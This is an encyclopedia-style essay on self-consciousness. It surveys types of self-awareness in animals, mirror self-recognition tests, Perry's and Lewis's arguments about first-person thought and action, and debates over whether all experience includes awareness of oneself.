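# Self-consciousness: introspection, self-knowledge and their role in action

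## What self-consciousness is

Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as oneself. It includes the ability to tell what one is thinking and why one is acting, and to form a view of one's own character and situation. English speakers express it with the words "I", "me" and "my". Philosophers have discussed it since antiquity, and it became a central topic in the seventeenth century, when John Locke made it part of his definition of a person. David Hume and Immanuel Kant later denied that people find a self as an object when they look inward. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists took little interest in self-consciousness before the 1980s and 1990s, and have since studied how infants and animals recognise themselves and how people come to feel that a body is their own. *The first-person perspective* (1998), a paper in *American Philosophical Quarterly*,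 opens by observing that many philosophers consider self-consciousness essential to being a person but agree much less about how to understand it.

Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) gives the example of someone who looks at an old photograph of themselves without realising who is in it. The viewer is aware of a person who happens to be the viewer, but this is not yet self-consciousness, because the viewer doesn't recognise that person as themselves.

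A person can know a fact about someone without realizing that they are that person. In Sophocles' *Oedipus Tyrannus*, King Oedipus of Thebes hunts for the man who killed Laius, an earlier king. Oedipus calls himself a stranger to the deed. He forbids everyone in the land to shelter the murderer or speak to him, and he prays that the killer, "whoever he is", will live out his days in misery. Oedipus is himself the killer, but he learns nothing about himself from the curse, though he understands every word of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the story to separate two things Oedipus might know: that the killer of Laius will meet a terrible fate, and that he himself will. For most of the play he knows only the first. Both concern the same man and the same fate, so Oedipus lacks a particular way of thinking about that man, which he would express with "I". When he acquires it,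 his behaviour changes at once, and he blinds himself.

### Neighbouring concepts

Several other things go by similar names, and much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating them. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept", one word for a number of different things. One of these is phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. A dog that treats its reflection as a strange dog presumably has a phenomenally conscious visual experience, although it does not recognize itself. The example distinguishes the two concepts but leaves open whether experience ever occurs with no self-consciousness at all, since some philosophers hold that every experience includes a faint awareness of being its subject, which requires no attention to oneself.

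Sentience, which is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. In *Animal Self-Awareness*, the philosopher DeGrazia describes an imaginary creature that feels hunger, thirst and pain and responds to each automatically, by moving towards food or water or by pulling away. The creature could suffer, but it would have no sense of itself as a distinct thing that has a location, lasts through time and can act on its surroundings.

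In everyday English, a "self-conscious" person is an embarrassed one, like a speaker who notices halfway through a talk that the audience is looking at a stain on his shirt. This kind of embarrassment seems to require self-consciousness in the philosopher's sense, because the stain will not trouble him until he realises that the shirt is his. A woman working out whether she can afford to change jobs is also self-conscious in the philosopher's sense, because she is thinking about herself, but she need not feel embarrassed.

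Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive states, such as one's confidence in an answer. People who feel that a name is on the tip of their tongue keep searching for it because of that feeling, and give up sooner without it. It is much less clear that they must also have a thought about themselves, and researchers who study metacognition in animals disagree on this point.

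Last, a system can have a self-model, an internal representation of its own body, states or future behaviour that it uses for prediction or control. A self-model may well be part of what self-consciousness requires, but it is not enough. A laptop stores a figure for its remaining battery charge and dims the screen when the figure is low. It uses a representation of its own state to control what it does, but hardly anyone would conclude that it is aware of itself. DeGrazia comes close to identifying the simplest kind of self-awareness with an integrated model of oneself within a wider world, but he also holds that a being with no consciousness has no awareness of any kind. On his view, if ants and bees are not conscious, they have no awareness of their place in the elaborate societies they live in.

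### Having a state and being aware of having it

A further distinction, between having a mental state and being aware that one has it, matters for nearly every dispute about self-knowledge. DeGrazia illustrates it with a newborn in pain. If she can feel pain before she has even the most rudimentary awareness of herself, then she feels it without being aware *that she* is feeling it, because she has no notion of herself as a being who has feelings. An adult with a toothache normally both feels the pain and knows that she is in pain, and the two occur together so reliably that they are easy to confuse.

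DeGrazia's newborn example rests on an assumption that not everyone would accept. Some theories hold that a state is conscious only if its owner somehow represents being in it. Defenders of those theories must either credit the newborn with a simple form of self-representation or deny that her pain is conscious. The distinction is easier to accept for states other than sensations. Beliefs and desires persist while nobody is attending to them. A man can also be defensive for a whole meeting, and say things he later regrets, without noticing that a colleague's remark has made him defensive. He is defensive whether or not he notices, but DeGrazia points out that noticing lets him keep quiet and decide the next day whether to reply.

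### Four types of self-awareness

DeGrazia's main claim is that there are several types of self-awareness (his term for self-consciousness). He distinguishes four and asks which animals have each.

The most widespread form is bodily agential self-awareness, which is awareness of one's own body as different from everything else, because one feels things in it and can move it directly. When an infant grabs her foot, she has a feeling in both her hand and her foot, but when she grabs a plastic block, she has a feeling only in her hand. After doing this enough times, she grasps that her hands and feet are part of *her*, and that she can bring back the feeling in her foot whenever she wants. DeGrazia also includes a sense of how one's limbs lie, bodily sensations, a sense of where one is and of persisting through time, and a sense of being able to act. He argues that at least mammals, birds and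 reptiles all have this form of self-awareness, and leaves the question open for insects. Frogs may lack it. In an experiment from the 1970s, a frog whose brain had been surgically rewired reversed left and right when detecting prey, yet still told them apart correctly when walking around obstacles. The frog apparently has one visual system for catching flies and another for getting about, with no single representation of the world that includes itself. DeGrazia notes that this is only one experiment and treats it only as support for a hypothesis.

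Social self-awareness is awareness of one's own position in relationships with others. A monkey that joins a fight to help a grooming partner has to know which fighter is its own ally, as well as who is fighting whom. Field studies found that vervet monkeys know who is related to whom and who outranks whom, and DeGrazia thinks awareness of their own place best explains how such animals behave. He holds that any type of self-awareness can be expressed in a sentence with a first-person pronoun, but admits that he does not know how an animal without language would represent the thought. A human observer can describe the monkey's thought as "he is my ally", but behaviour alone may not show whether anything in the monkey corresponds to the "my".

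Introspective awareness is awareness of one's own mental states, such as being hungry, angry or unsure. In experiments on this awareness, the psychologist David Smith and his colleagues trained monkeys to classify patterns on a screen with a joystick. A correct answer earned a food pellet, and a wrong one brought a delay, which the monkeys hated. The monkeys then learned that they could choose "pass", which gave no pellet but took them straight to the next trial. They often passed on difficult trials, as if they could tell that they did not know the answer.

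The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler interpretation: the monkeys may have learned a third category of pattern, the in-between ones, and a third response to go with it. In that case they were judging only the screen, not their own minds. DeGrazia answers with later versions of the test. Experimenters withheld the food and the delays until the end of a series of trials, which made it harder to learn by rote which pattern led to food. Monkeys who had mastered the pass option also transferred it at once to memory tasks, where the difficulty lies in what the animal can recall and a category of in-between patterns helps much less. These results make the simpler interpretation less likely, but the monkeys may still be responding to a feeling of uncertainty, as people do when a name is on the tip of the tongue, without any awareness that the uncertainty is theirs.

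Narrative identity, the richest of the four types, is awareness of one's life as something like a story, with detailed memories, values, relationships, projects and plans. A man who thinks of himself as the grandson of a Sicilian immigrant and intends to learn Italian before he dies has a narrative identity. Children seem to begin acquiring it at age three or four. DeGrazia thinks it is the type most likely to be exclusively human, though he does not rule out great apes, whales and dolphins.

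### Why one word causes trouble

Self-consciousness does not seem to be a single capacity that one test could detect. The test most often proposed uses a mirror. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup put red marks on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees, where they could not see them directly. When the chimpanzees woke and found a mirror, they touched the marks. Most children do the same by the age of two, but monkeys generally do not. Monkeys do, however, keep track of their allies and decline questions they are likely to get wrong, which suggests that they have some self-awareness the mirror test does not detect.

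It is also unclear what passing the test shows. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected that an animal can pass just by using an unfamiliar kind of feedback about its body to guide its movements, which requires no conception of a self. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that passing seems to go together with experiencing shame and embarrassment, which skill with visual feedback would not obviously explain. So passing may well be evidence of some kind of self-consciousness, though failing is only weak evidence that an animal has none of any kind.

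One person can also have some types of self-consciousness without others. An accident left a patient known as K.C. without episodic memory, the capacity to recall particular events from his own past. Such memories make up much of a person's life story, yet K.C. appears to have remained self-conscious in other respects.

The types may still be connected. DeGrazia argues that a recollection would be useless to an animal that did not recognise it *as* a memory, so any animal with episodic memories must have some introspective awareness. This would make introspection very common among animals, and it is probably the weakest step in his case. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and when, but they could store this as facts, the way people know the date of a battle, without reliving the hiding. Many researchers therefore think there is no compelling evidence of episodic memory in other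 animals.

The ambiguity is most misleading in general claims about what self-consciousness is for. A dog that runs through the house to fetch a bone it left in the yard has to know its own location and what it can do. This is a good reason to think that purposeful action requires bodily self-awareness, but it gives no reason to think that the dog must know its own motives. Similarly, evidence that people misjudge why they acted does not suggest that they are wrong about where their hands are.

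Distinguishing these types leaves three questions. The first is what self-consciousness adds to consciousness, and in particular whether the newborn's pain would change, or matter more, once she knew that it was hers. The second is how well self-consciousness lets people know their own motives, which they can have without noticing, and how a researcher could check. The third is whether acting for reasons and planning ahead depend on self-consciousness and, if so, whether the dog's kind is enough.

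## Thinking of oneself as oneself

Oedipus could have collected facts about the killer of Laius for years without learning that he himself was the killer. He lacked a first-person thought, one he would have expressed with "I". Since the 1960s philosophers have tried to work out what such thoughts contribute, and the most disputed claim is that nobody could act without them.

### "She herself"

English sentences about what people believe are often ambiguous on this point. Suppose Jane reads that the holder of a certain lottery ticket is rich, and does not realise that the ticket is hers. In one sense, "Jane believes that she is rich" is then true, since the person she believes to be rich is Jane. In the more usual sense it is false, because Jane would not say "I am rich". The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda pointed out this ambiguity in 1966, and wrote "she*" for the usual sense. The Stanford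 Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the more natural "she herself", so that "Jane believes that she herself is rich" is true only if Jane's belief is self-conscious.

Castañeda also argued that no name or description can replace "he himself" or "she herself". One of his examples, which the philosopher David Lewis discusses, is "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire." Here "the editor of *Soul*" cannot replace "he". If the magazine's owners appointed a new editor this morning and have not told him yet, he may know that he himself is a millionaire without knowing whether the editor of *Soul* is one.

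*On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) retells another of Castañeda's cases, in which a soldier performs heroic deeds in a battle and then suffers an injury that causes amnesia. He could read every account of the battle and come to admire its hero, but he would not learn from any sentence in them that he was reading about himself.

### The shopper with the torn sack

The best-known example comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with each lap, but Perry never caught up with anyone. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his cart.

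Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He would have expressed his new belief as "I am making a mess", and he calls the "I" an essential indexical. An indexical is a word such as "I", "now" or "this", whose reference depends on who uses it and when or where. The "I" is essential because the explanation of his behaviour fails without it. "I came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Listeners don't notice that this second belief is needed, because they assume that he knows his own name. But a man who thought he was de Gaulle would also have stopped on coming to believe that de Gaulle was making a mess.

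Descriptions have the same problem. Even if Perry was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still have had to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might also be wrong, if he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket but forgotten both. His belief about the bearded philosopher would then be false, while his belief that he was making a mess would still be true, so they cannot be the same belief.

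How Perry describes the messy shopper matters even when his belief is about the right man. To show this, he imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He sees a reflection of a reflection of himself, takes it for a shopper on the other side of the counter, and says, truly, "I believe that he is making a mess." His belief is now about the right man, but it makes him walk faster.

The same thing happens with times and places. A professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon sits in his office at noon, and gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. A man who wrote a hiking guide stands lost beside a lake he described in it. He knows the best route out from Gilmore Lake, but he does not move until he believes that *this* is Gilmore Lake. His answers on a true-or-false exam about the geography of the wilderness would be the same before and after that moment, except on sentences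 with words like "this".

Perry's solution is to distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Anybody can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the state that goes with the words "I am making a mess". The state explains what people do. All well-meaning shoppers in that state will check their carts, although each believes something about a different person. Similarly, the professor believes the same thing about noon all day, but the state in which he believes it changes, leading him first to prepare, then to get out of his chair, and afterwards, if he missed the meeting, to apologise.

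This solution requires no facts that only one person can know. Some philosophers accept such facts, or at least thoughts that only one person can think, and Perry admits that he has no decisive argument against them. But he believes in a single world that everyone shares, and his discovery in the supermarket gives him no reason to abandon that belief. Anyone who saw his cart could already have known what he learned.

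### The two gods

Lewis drew a more radical conclusion in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). He imagines two gods who live in the same world. One lives on top of the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on top of the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every true proposition, meaning every true claim about what their world is like, including where each god lives and what he throws. But neither knows which of the two he is.

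If this is possible, the gods are ignorant of something other than a proposition, because they already know every true proposition. Lewis says each god lacks a correct *self-ascription*. If the god on the tallest mountain found out who he was, he would ascribe to himself the property of living on the tallest mountain. The other god lives in the same world but lacks that property, so the first god would not learn anything more about which world he lives in by ascribing it to himself.

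The case may not be possible, since a god who decided to throw something and then looked to see which mountain it came from would seem to find out at once where he was. Lewis suggests that the gods might be unable to find out because they see every part of their world equally well, and so cannot tell where they are looking from. He also considers the objection that the gods do lack knowledge of a proposition. On this view, there may be a second world exactly like theirs except that the two gods have swapped places, and neither god knows which world is his. Lewis answers that telling them would not help, because a god who knew he was in the first world still would not know which of its two mountains he was on.

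Lewis goes on to treat *all* belief as self-ascription. Someone who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this arguably makes every belief an instance of self-consciousness. Self-consciousness would then be very common, since even a mouse that believes there is cheese behind the wall would have it. Self-ascription in Lewis's sense probably requires less than awareness of oneself as oneself, so his theory of belief can be right even if mice never think about themselves.

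### Whether action requires "I"

Many philosophers have concluded from such cases that first-person thought is indispensable to explaining action. Even two of its leading critics, Cappelen and Dever (2017), in a review of Bermúdez's *Understanding 'I'*, describe the view that indexicals are essential as a form of orthodoxy. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. Perry stopped chasing the shopper because his beliefs changed.
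2. For any name or description of Perry, he could have believed that the person it picks out was making a mess and kept walking, because he might not have realised that he was that person.
3. Adding the belief "I am that person" repairs the explanation, but only by bringing back "I".
4. So no explanation of why Perry stopped is complete unless it includes a first-person thought.
5. The same is true of actions in general.

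The claims about Perry's own case are hard to fault, but generalizing from it to all action is much less secure. In their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Cappelen and Dever argue that the case is an example of a familiar phenomenon that philosophers call opacity. In explanations of action, replacing one name or description of a person with another can turn a good explanation into a bad one. Someone waiting at an airport for Jones will wave at a man only if she believes that he is Jones. Believing that he is the tallest man in the hall will not make her wave, even if Jones is the tallest man there. Metapsychology's review of *The Inessential Indexical* illustrates the point with Lois Lane, who may believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can. Nobody infers from this that the name "Superman" has some deep connection with action, and Cappelen and Dever think that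 we should not infer it about the word "I" from cases like Perry's.

Torre and Weber reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that the two kinds of case differ, in part because objective information is enough to clear up a case like Lois's but not a first-person case. Lois needs only to learn that Clark Kent is Superman. Lewis's gods already know every truth of that sort, yet they still don't know which god they are. This seems right, and it means that first-person ignorance is not just ordinary confusion about names. But first-person thought could be special in this way without being necessary for action.

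Cappelen and Dever also argue directly that first-person thought is not necessary for action. They describe a man called François who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet, and they explain his action without attributing any first-person thoughts to him. François believes that someone is about to shoot François. He wants François not to get shot and believes that François will be safe if François ducks under the table, so he ducks.

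Other people in the room might have the same beliefs and the same desire, but they do not duck. Cappelen and Dever explain this by saying that every agent has an "action inventory", the range of actions it can perform, and that an intention leads to action only when it matches something in that range. Only François can perform the action of François ducking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* reports Dilip Ninan's objection that François and a bystander, Anais, can both duck, so a list of available actions does not explain why he ducks while she runs for help.

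Cappelen and Dever (2017) say in *Action without the First Person Perspective* that they meant the inventory only as a proof of concept, and they add further examples. The most useful is a robot called Robbie, who keeps a map of the world with its origin at the centre of the earth. Robbie appears on the map as one more object, labelled "R". When his program tells him to put a book on a table, he finds the book nearest to R, activates the movements that close the distance between R and the book, and carries the book to the table. His designers also give him goals, so that he starts doing such things without a command. Cappelen and Dever claim that Robbie does not in any sense know which object he is, yet he seems to act. Anyone who denies that he acts has to say what is missing, and they cannot just define first-person beliefs as whatever beliefs lead to action, since that would make their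 view trivially true.

José Luis Bermúdez took up the challenge in 2017. Morgan, in *Temporal indexicals are essential*, quotes his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A set of beliefs and desires does not correctly reconstruct an agent's reasoning if someone could have all of them and not perform the action.
2. Someone who has all the beliefs and desires in an impersonal explanation will still not act if she believes that she is not the person they refer to.
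3. It is always possible to have all those beliefs and desires and also believe that one is not that person.
4. So impersonal explanations are incomplete.

If François has lost his memory and thinks his name is Pierre, he can have all the beliefs and desires in Cappelen and Dever's explanation and still stay in his chair.

There are several ways to resist this argument. Ofra Magidor points out that many things, such as paralysis, can stop people from acting on their beliefs and desires. A complete explanation therefore can't be required to rule out every failure to act, or first-person explanations would be incomplete too. Bermúdez could make an exception for obstacles like paralysis, but his critics could then say that François's belief that he is Pierre is just another obstacle.

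Morgan objects that some explanations of action don't refer to the agent at all. For example, Herman closes a door because he believes that Nora is in danger and will be safe if it is closed. Requiring that Herman not disbelieve "I am Nora" would be absurd. A defender of Bermúdez might insist that Herman must also want *himself* to close the door. But people make a fist without wanting to twitch the muscles in their arms, because something below conscious thought selects the means. Morgan sees no proof that closing a door could not work the same way.

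He also borrows an idea from Ruth Millikan, who thinks that each person has an inner name for herself, which Morgan writes as "@RM" in Millikan's case. The name is "active", meaning that thoughts containing it lead directly to movements of her body. She expresses it in speech as "I", but it always refers to her, as an ordinary name does, so it isn't an indexical. If Millikan is right, François could act on a thought with no indexical in it, and he could hardly believe that he was not the person it was about. This is a good objection to the claim that *indexicals* are essential, but a much weaker one to the claim that self-consciousness is. Millikan's inner name has a role that no other name has, and having such a name may be what it is to think of oneself as oneself.

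In 2016 Babb offered a different defence of the first person, based on intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who take this approach say that practical reasoning is about what one will do oneself, and that it ends in an intention one can fulfil only by doing the thing oneself. François's impersonal beliefs about François cannot settle what *he* is going to do. Some intentions do not seem to involve thinking of oneself, such as a person's intention that some shoelaces be tied. Morgan cites Babb for the view that reports of such intentions are abbreviations, and that the person really intends to see to it herself that the laces get tied.

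Morgan isn't convinced. He might intend that the birds in his garden have enough food, while hoping that there will be enough worms. If the worms turn up, his intention succeeds, although he has not seen to anything. One could reply that this is closer to a hope, together with a plan to put out seed if necessary. A more serious difficulty is that even an intention to do something oneself may not contain a thought about oneself. Perhaps François simply intends *to duck*, and his intention doesn't specify who is to do it. Babb needs an argument against that possibility.

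Morgan thinks there is a better case for "now". A name can work as a permanent trigger for action because the same person uses it repeatedly. But a moment occurs only once, so a permanent inner name for noon today could not get the professor out of his chair. He needs a thought that refers to the time at which he has it, which makes it an indexical. If Morgan is right, Cappelen and Dever are wrong that indexicals have no interesting connection with action, though the indexical that agents cannot do without may be "now" rather than "I". Perry's use of "I" to explain why he stopped still stands. When ordinary people are mistaken about who they are, what they do depends on what they believe in the first person, but nobody has shown that this must be true of every possible agent.

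### A name for oneself is not enough

Robbie's label "R" refers to Robbie, and Robbie is the one who uses it. The word "I" seems similar, since the obvious rule is that it refers to whoever says or writes it. Some cases are awkward for this rule. If someone leaves a note saying "I am not here now" on the door of a colleague who is off sick, the "I" seems to refer to the sick colleague. In 1975 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised a deeper problem for the idea that this rule is all there is to "I".

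She imagined a community in which everyone has two names. One, a letter from "B" to "Z", is printed on the person's chest, and others use it to report what that person does. The other, on the inside of the wrist, is "A" for everybody, and people use it to report their own actions. "A" therefore refers to whoever says it, just as the obvious rule for "I" requires.

Anscombe argued that these people might still not be self-conscious. A speaker could use "A" to refer reliably to herself, yet notice and report an action of the body with "A" on its wrist just as she would anyone else's, without ever thinking of it as something that *she* was doing.

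The natural repair is to say that "I" is the word each person uses to refer to *herself*, as herself. Anscombe replies that only someone who already understands "I" can make sense of this, so it cannot explain what "I" adds. Bermúdez calls this circle the paradox of self-consciousness. The obvious rule may still correctly state what the word refers to, and some philosophers reply that it was never meant to explain self-consciousness. But the circle does mean that an animal or a machine could have a symbol for itself, and use it correctly, without being aware of itself as itself.

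Anscombe went further and claimed that "I" does not refer to anything. She imagined a person in a sensory deprivation tank, under anaesthetic and with amnesia, who can still wonder "How did I get into this mess?" This person senses nothing, so "I" cannot mean something like "this body here". Gareth Evans replied that "I" is more like "here" than "this". In his view, a person has certain ways of getting information about herself, and this information guides what she does, just as information about the place she is in guides her when she thinks of it as "here". The "A"-users lack this direct connection between information about themselves and what they do.

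### The broken arm and the felt pain

Some first-person thoughts also seem to be protected from mistakes about whom they concern. Ludwig Wittgenstein described someone lying in a tangle of bodies, perhaps after an accident, who sees a broken arm and thinks "I have a broken arm." He could be right that the arm is broken but wrong that it is his. But if he feels a pain in his arm and thinks "I have a pain," it makes no sense for him to wonder whether the pain is really his.

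Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*, a term derived from Sydney Shoemaker's work in 1968. Someone makes an error of misidentification when they know that one thing has a property but mistake that thing for another. In the tangle, the man knows that *that* person has a broken arm and wrongly believes that he is that person. A first-person thought is immune to this error if the thinker came to it in a way that cannot involve mistaking someone else for himself. A thought based on feeling a pain is immune because the thinker does not first discover a pain and then work out who has it.

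This kind of immunity is narrower than infallibility. The man might be wrong that he is in pain, if what he feels is really intense cold, but he can't be wrong about who feels it. Immunity also depends on how someone came to a belief, not just on its content. Somebody who notices her own jealousy while introspecting can't be wrong about whose jealousy it is. But if she believes she is jealous because she overheard her analyst say that "Smith" is jealous, and her name is Smith, she could be wrong about whose it is, because the analyst may have meant another Smith. Philosophers dispute how far immunity extends, and some people with schizophrenia report thoughts in their own minds that they say belong to someone else.

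Wittgenstein thought that this immunity helps explain why people believe in souls. In his view, a man who judges that he is in pain isn't identifying anything. People see that he isn't identifying a body as his own, and are tempted to conclude that he must be identifying something that isn't a body.

This also helps to explain what is missing in Anscombe's community. The "A"-users might have to identify themselves every time, by checking which body has "A" on its wrist. If all of someone's thoughts about herself were like that, she could always ask "but is that one me?", and checking another wrist would not answer that. So at least some thoughts about oneself cannot depend on recognising anyone.

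### Mirrors

Recognising oneself in a mirror is more like the case of the broken arm. The image shows somebody with a mark on their face, and the viewer must take a further step to conclude "I have a mark on my face." Perry failed to take this step when he mistook his reflection for another shopper. Gallup's mark test checks whether an animal takes it.

Chimpanzees at first react to a mirror as if they were seeing another chimpanzee. After a while they start using it to attend to their own bodies, for instance to groom parts they cannot otherwise see. Gallup devised the test to get firmer evidence than this. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, his chimpanzees could not smell the marks or otherwise detect them without the mirror, and they showed no sign of noticing them until they were in front of it. Human infants typically begin to respond to the mirror in this self-directed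 way between 18 and 24 months.

Heyes's explanation is that the animals are only using a new kind of feedback about their bodies. This relies on an ability they need anyway, because any animal that moves around without constantly bumping into things has to distinguish sensations caused by its own body from sensations caused by other things. In front of a mirror, it can notice that what it sees changes whenever it moves. Heyes also suspected that some of the touching was a side effect of the anaesthetic, since chimpanzees touch their faces a lot as they wake up. Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues tested this in 1997 by comparing marked and unmarked parts of the face. The chimpanzees touched the marked parts more when they had a mirror, which drowsy face-touching would not explain. However, this result is compatible with her account of how they use the mirror.

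Experiments on the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, have made the dispute harder to settle. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and his colleagues injected a brown mark under the skin of each fish's throat, where the fish could see it only in a mirror. Three of the four fish scraped their throats after looking in the mirror, but not when the mark was transparent or when there was no mirror.

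Four fish is a very small sample, and Gallup objected that a brown spot looks like a parasite, which cleaner wrasse have evolved to notice on other fish. In 2022 Kohda's group reported that all 14 fish in a new sample scraped their throats. Blue and green marks did not have this effect, which suggests that the resemblance to a parasite matters. But the fish did not scrape when they saw *another* fish with a brown mark, so seeing an apparent parasite was not enough by itself.

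The group's 2023 study bears more directly on Heyes's explanation because it used photographs, which do not move when the fish moves and so provide no feedback to match. Fish that had experience with mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not photographs of themselves. When the researchers showed eight fish a photograph of themselves with a brown mark added to the throat, six scraped their own throats. They did not do so after seeing a familiar fish with the same mark.

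Matching movements to an image may be how the fish learned what they look like, but it cannot fully explain this. They seem to remember their own appearance and connect it with their own bodies. Kohda and his colleagues take this as evidence that the fish have a mental image of themselves. But a fish could do this with a stored picture of a face and a learned connection from that picture to its own throat, much as Robbie does with a label on a map. Further mark tests are unlikely to show whether such a connection already amounts to thinking "I have a mark", which is the question Anscombe raised about people who call themselves "A".

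## Whether all consciousness includes self-consciousness

Many philosophers believe that a woman absorbed in a piece of music is self-conscious even if she is not thinking about herself, because nobody can have an experience without some awareness of being its subject. On this view, any fish that has experiences is aware of itself in a minimal way, whether or not it can recognize itself in a mirror, and the ability to think "I" only develops an awareness that every conscious creature already has. If the view is wrong, self-consciousness may begin with that ability.

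The main arguments that all consciousness includes self-consciousness have little in common. One is about what happens when people reflect, another is about what makes a mental state conscious, and the oldest is about how a person's experiences belong together.

### Recognising oneself in reflection

Johann Gottlieb Fichte, a German philosopher writing in the 1790s, thought that looking inward raises much the same problem as Perry's mirrors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpreters known as the Heidelberg School read him as objecting that Descartes, Locke and even Kant had treated the self as an object that people find by reflecting. But someone who finds an object still has to realise that it is herself. Dan Zahavi, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, defends a version of this argument that covers all experience. It goes roughly like this:

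1. When a person reflects on a pain, she recognises it as hers.
2. She can do this only if she is already aware of herself in some other way, just as she can recognise her face in a photograph only if she knows what she looks like.
3. If this other awareness also came from reflection, the same question would arise about it, and so on without end.
4. So she has an awareness of herself that does not come from reflection.
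5. That awareness was part of the pain before she reflected on it, and the same is true of every other experience.

Phenomenologists, who study experience as people live through it, call this pre-reflective self-awareness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* illustrates it with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a man counting the cigarettes in a case. His attention is on the cigarettes, but if someone asks what he is doing, he replies at once, "I am counting." Sartre concluded that the man had been aware of his counting all along without attending to it.

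Zahavi holds that all experiences share a feature he calls "for-me-ness". I may see that you are sad, but only you live through your sadness, so it is present to you in a way that it is not present to me. On his view, for-me-ness is the way in which a person has every sensation, not an extra sensation of "me" alongside, for example, the smell of burnt hay.

### Representing oneself as being in a state

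The higher-order theory of consciousness, which the philosopher David Rosenthal proposed in 1986, leads to a similar conclusion for a different reason. Its premise is that a mental state is not conscious if its owner is in no way aware of being in it. It also holds that to be aware of a state is to represent it, so a pain is conscious only if its owner has a further thought about it.

In this further thought, the person in pain must represent *herself* as being in pain. The thought that a pain is occurring is not enough, because a nurse who knows that her patient is in pain has such a thought, and it does not make the pain conscious. If this is correct, every conscious state comes with a representation of oneself.

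Aristotle already saw that such a view threatens an infinite regress, since the further thought seems to need another thought to make it conscious. Rosenthal answers that the further thought is usually unconscious. People with a toothache therefore don't have to notice themselves thinking "I am in pain", although on his theory they do think it.

Not every theory of this type involves the self. David Armstrong held that a state becomes conscious when its owner perceives it by a kind of inner sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness of Self* notes that this perception, as he described it, does not attribute the state to anyone. The nurse is not a problem for Armstrong's theory, because she does not perceive her patient's pain by inner sense. If people can perceive only their own states this way, the perception need not represent whose states they are. So a person could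 be aware of all her conscious states without being aware of herself.

On Uriah Kriegel's self-representational theory, a conscious state represents itself as well as the world, so no separate thought about it is needed. He follows Franz Brentano, who said that someone listening to a melody is aware, in a single mental act, of both the melody and hearing it. Phenomenologists agree that there is only one act, but deny that the hearing becomes an object for itself. Kriegel finds this mysterious and says it amounts to positing an "intrinsic glow". Yet he admits that a state is much more intimately related to itself than representations usually are to what they represent, so the two positions may be closer than they sound.

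### Holding experiences together

Kant's argument starts from the unity of experience. A woman at a concert hears the violin, sees the violinist and feels the hard seat, and she has these experiences together, unlike three people who have one each. In outline, the argument is:

1. Conscious experience is always unified, in that the experiences someone has together belong to a single consciousness.
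2. They belong to a single consciousness only if one subject can take them together as hers.
3. To do that, she must be able to think of each of them that she is the one who has it. In Kant's words, "the 'I think' must be able to accompany all my representations".
4. Only a self-conscious subject could think this, so conscious experience requires self-consciousness.

The "I" in "I think" does not describe anything. Kant thought that its only function is to mark experiences as belonging together.

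Even if every premise of Kant's argument is true, the woman may never think about herself during the concert. The argument would show only that conscious beings must have a *capacity* for self-consciousness, which is a weaker claim than Zahavi and Rosenthal make about each experience. This capacity is still demanding, because it is the ability to think "I".

### Hume's search

In 1739 David Hume reported that when he looked for his self, he found only perceptions, such as heat, cold, love and hatred. "I never can catch myself at any time without a perception," he wrote. He concluded that the idea of oneself is only the idea of a collection of perceptions. If every experience included awareness of oneself, one would expect Hume to have found it.

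Hume's report is a problem for anyone who thinks that introspection finds the self as an object. But Kant and the phenomenologists agree with Hume that nobody finds the self that way. Roderick Chisholm pointed out that Hume described his results in the first person. Hume found perceptions that *he* was having, which suggests that he was aware of them as his own. A follower of Hume could answer that Hume added the "I" only when he wrote up his results. Robert Howell, for instance, suggests that "I" means something like "the person who has this sensation", so people need to be aware only of the sensation. But then it would be odd that nobody can sensibly wonder whose sensation it is.

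Hume may have looked for the self in the wrong place, since people also feel their bodies from the inside. But M. G. F. Martin argues that if this bodily awareness were what lets people think of themselves as themselves, it would not leave open whether they are identical with their bodies. Descartes could coherently wonder whether he was identical with his.

Sartre partly agreed with Hume. He believed that consciousness is always aware of itself, but not of an *ego* that it belongs to, because people construct the ego later, when they reflect. It is doubtful that this awareness of experience amounts to awareness of oneself as oneself. Zahavi replies that the first-personal character of experience is already a minimal self. Much of the later dispute about drugs and meditation depends on whether one accepts Zahavi's claim.

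### Where the arguments are weakest

Joseph Schear criticised the idea of pre-reflective self-awareness in 2009. The idea's weakest point is probably the inference from what people notice when they reflect to what they were aware of before reflecting. The man counting cigarettes in Sartre's example can immediately say what he is doing, but this shows only that he could become aware of it immediately. Someone who is asked where she grew up also answers at once, but nobody infers that she was already aware of her home town.

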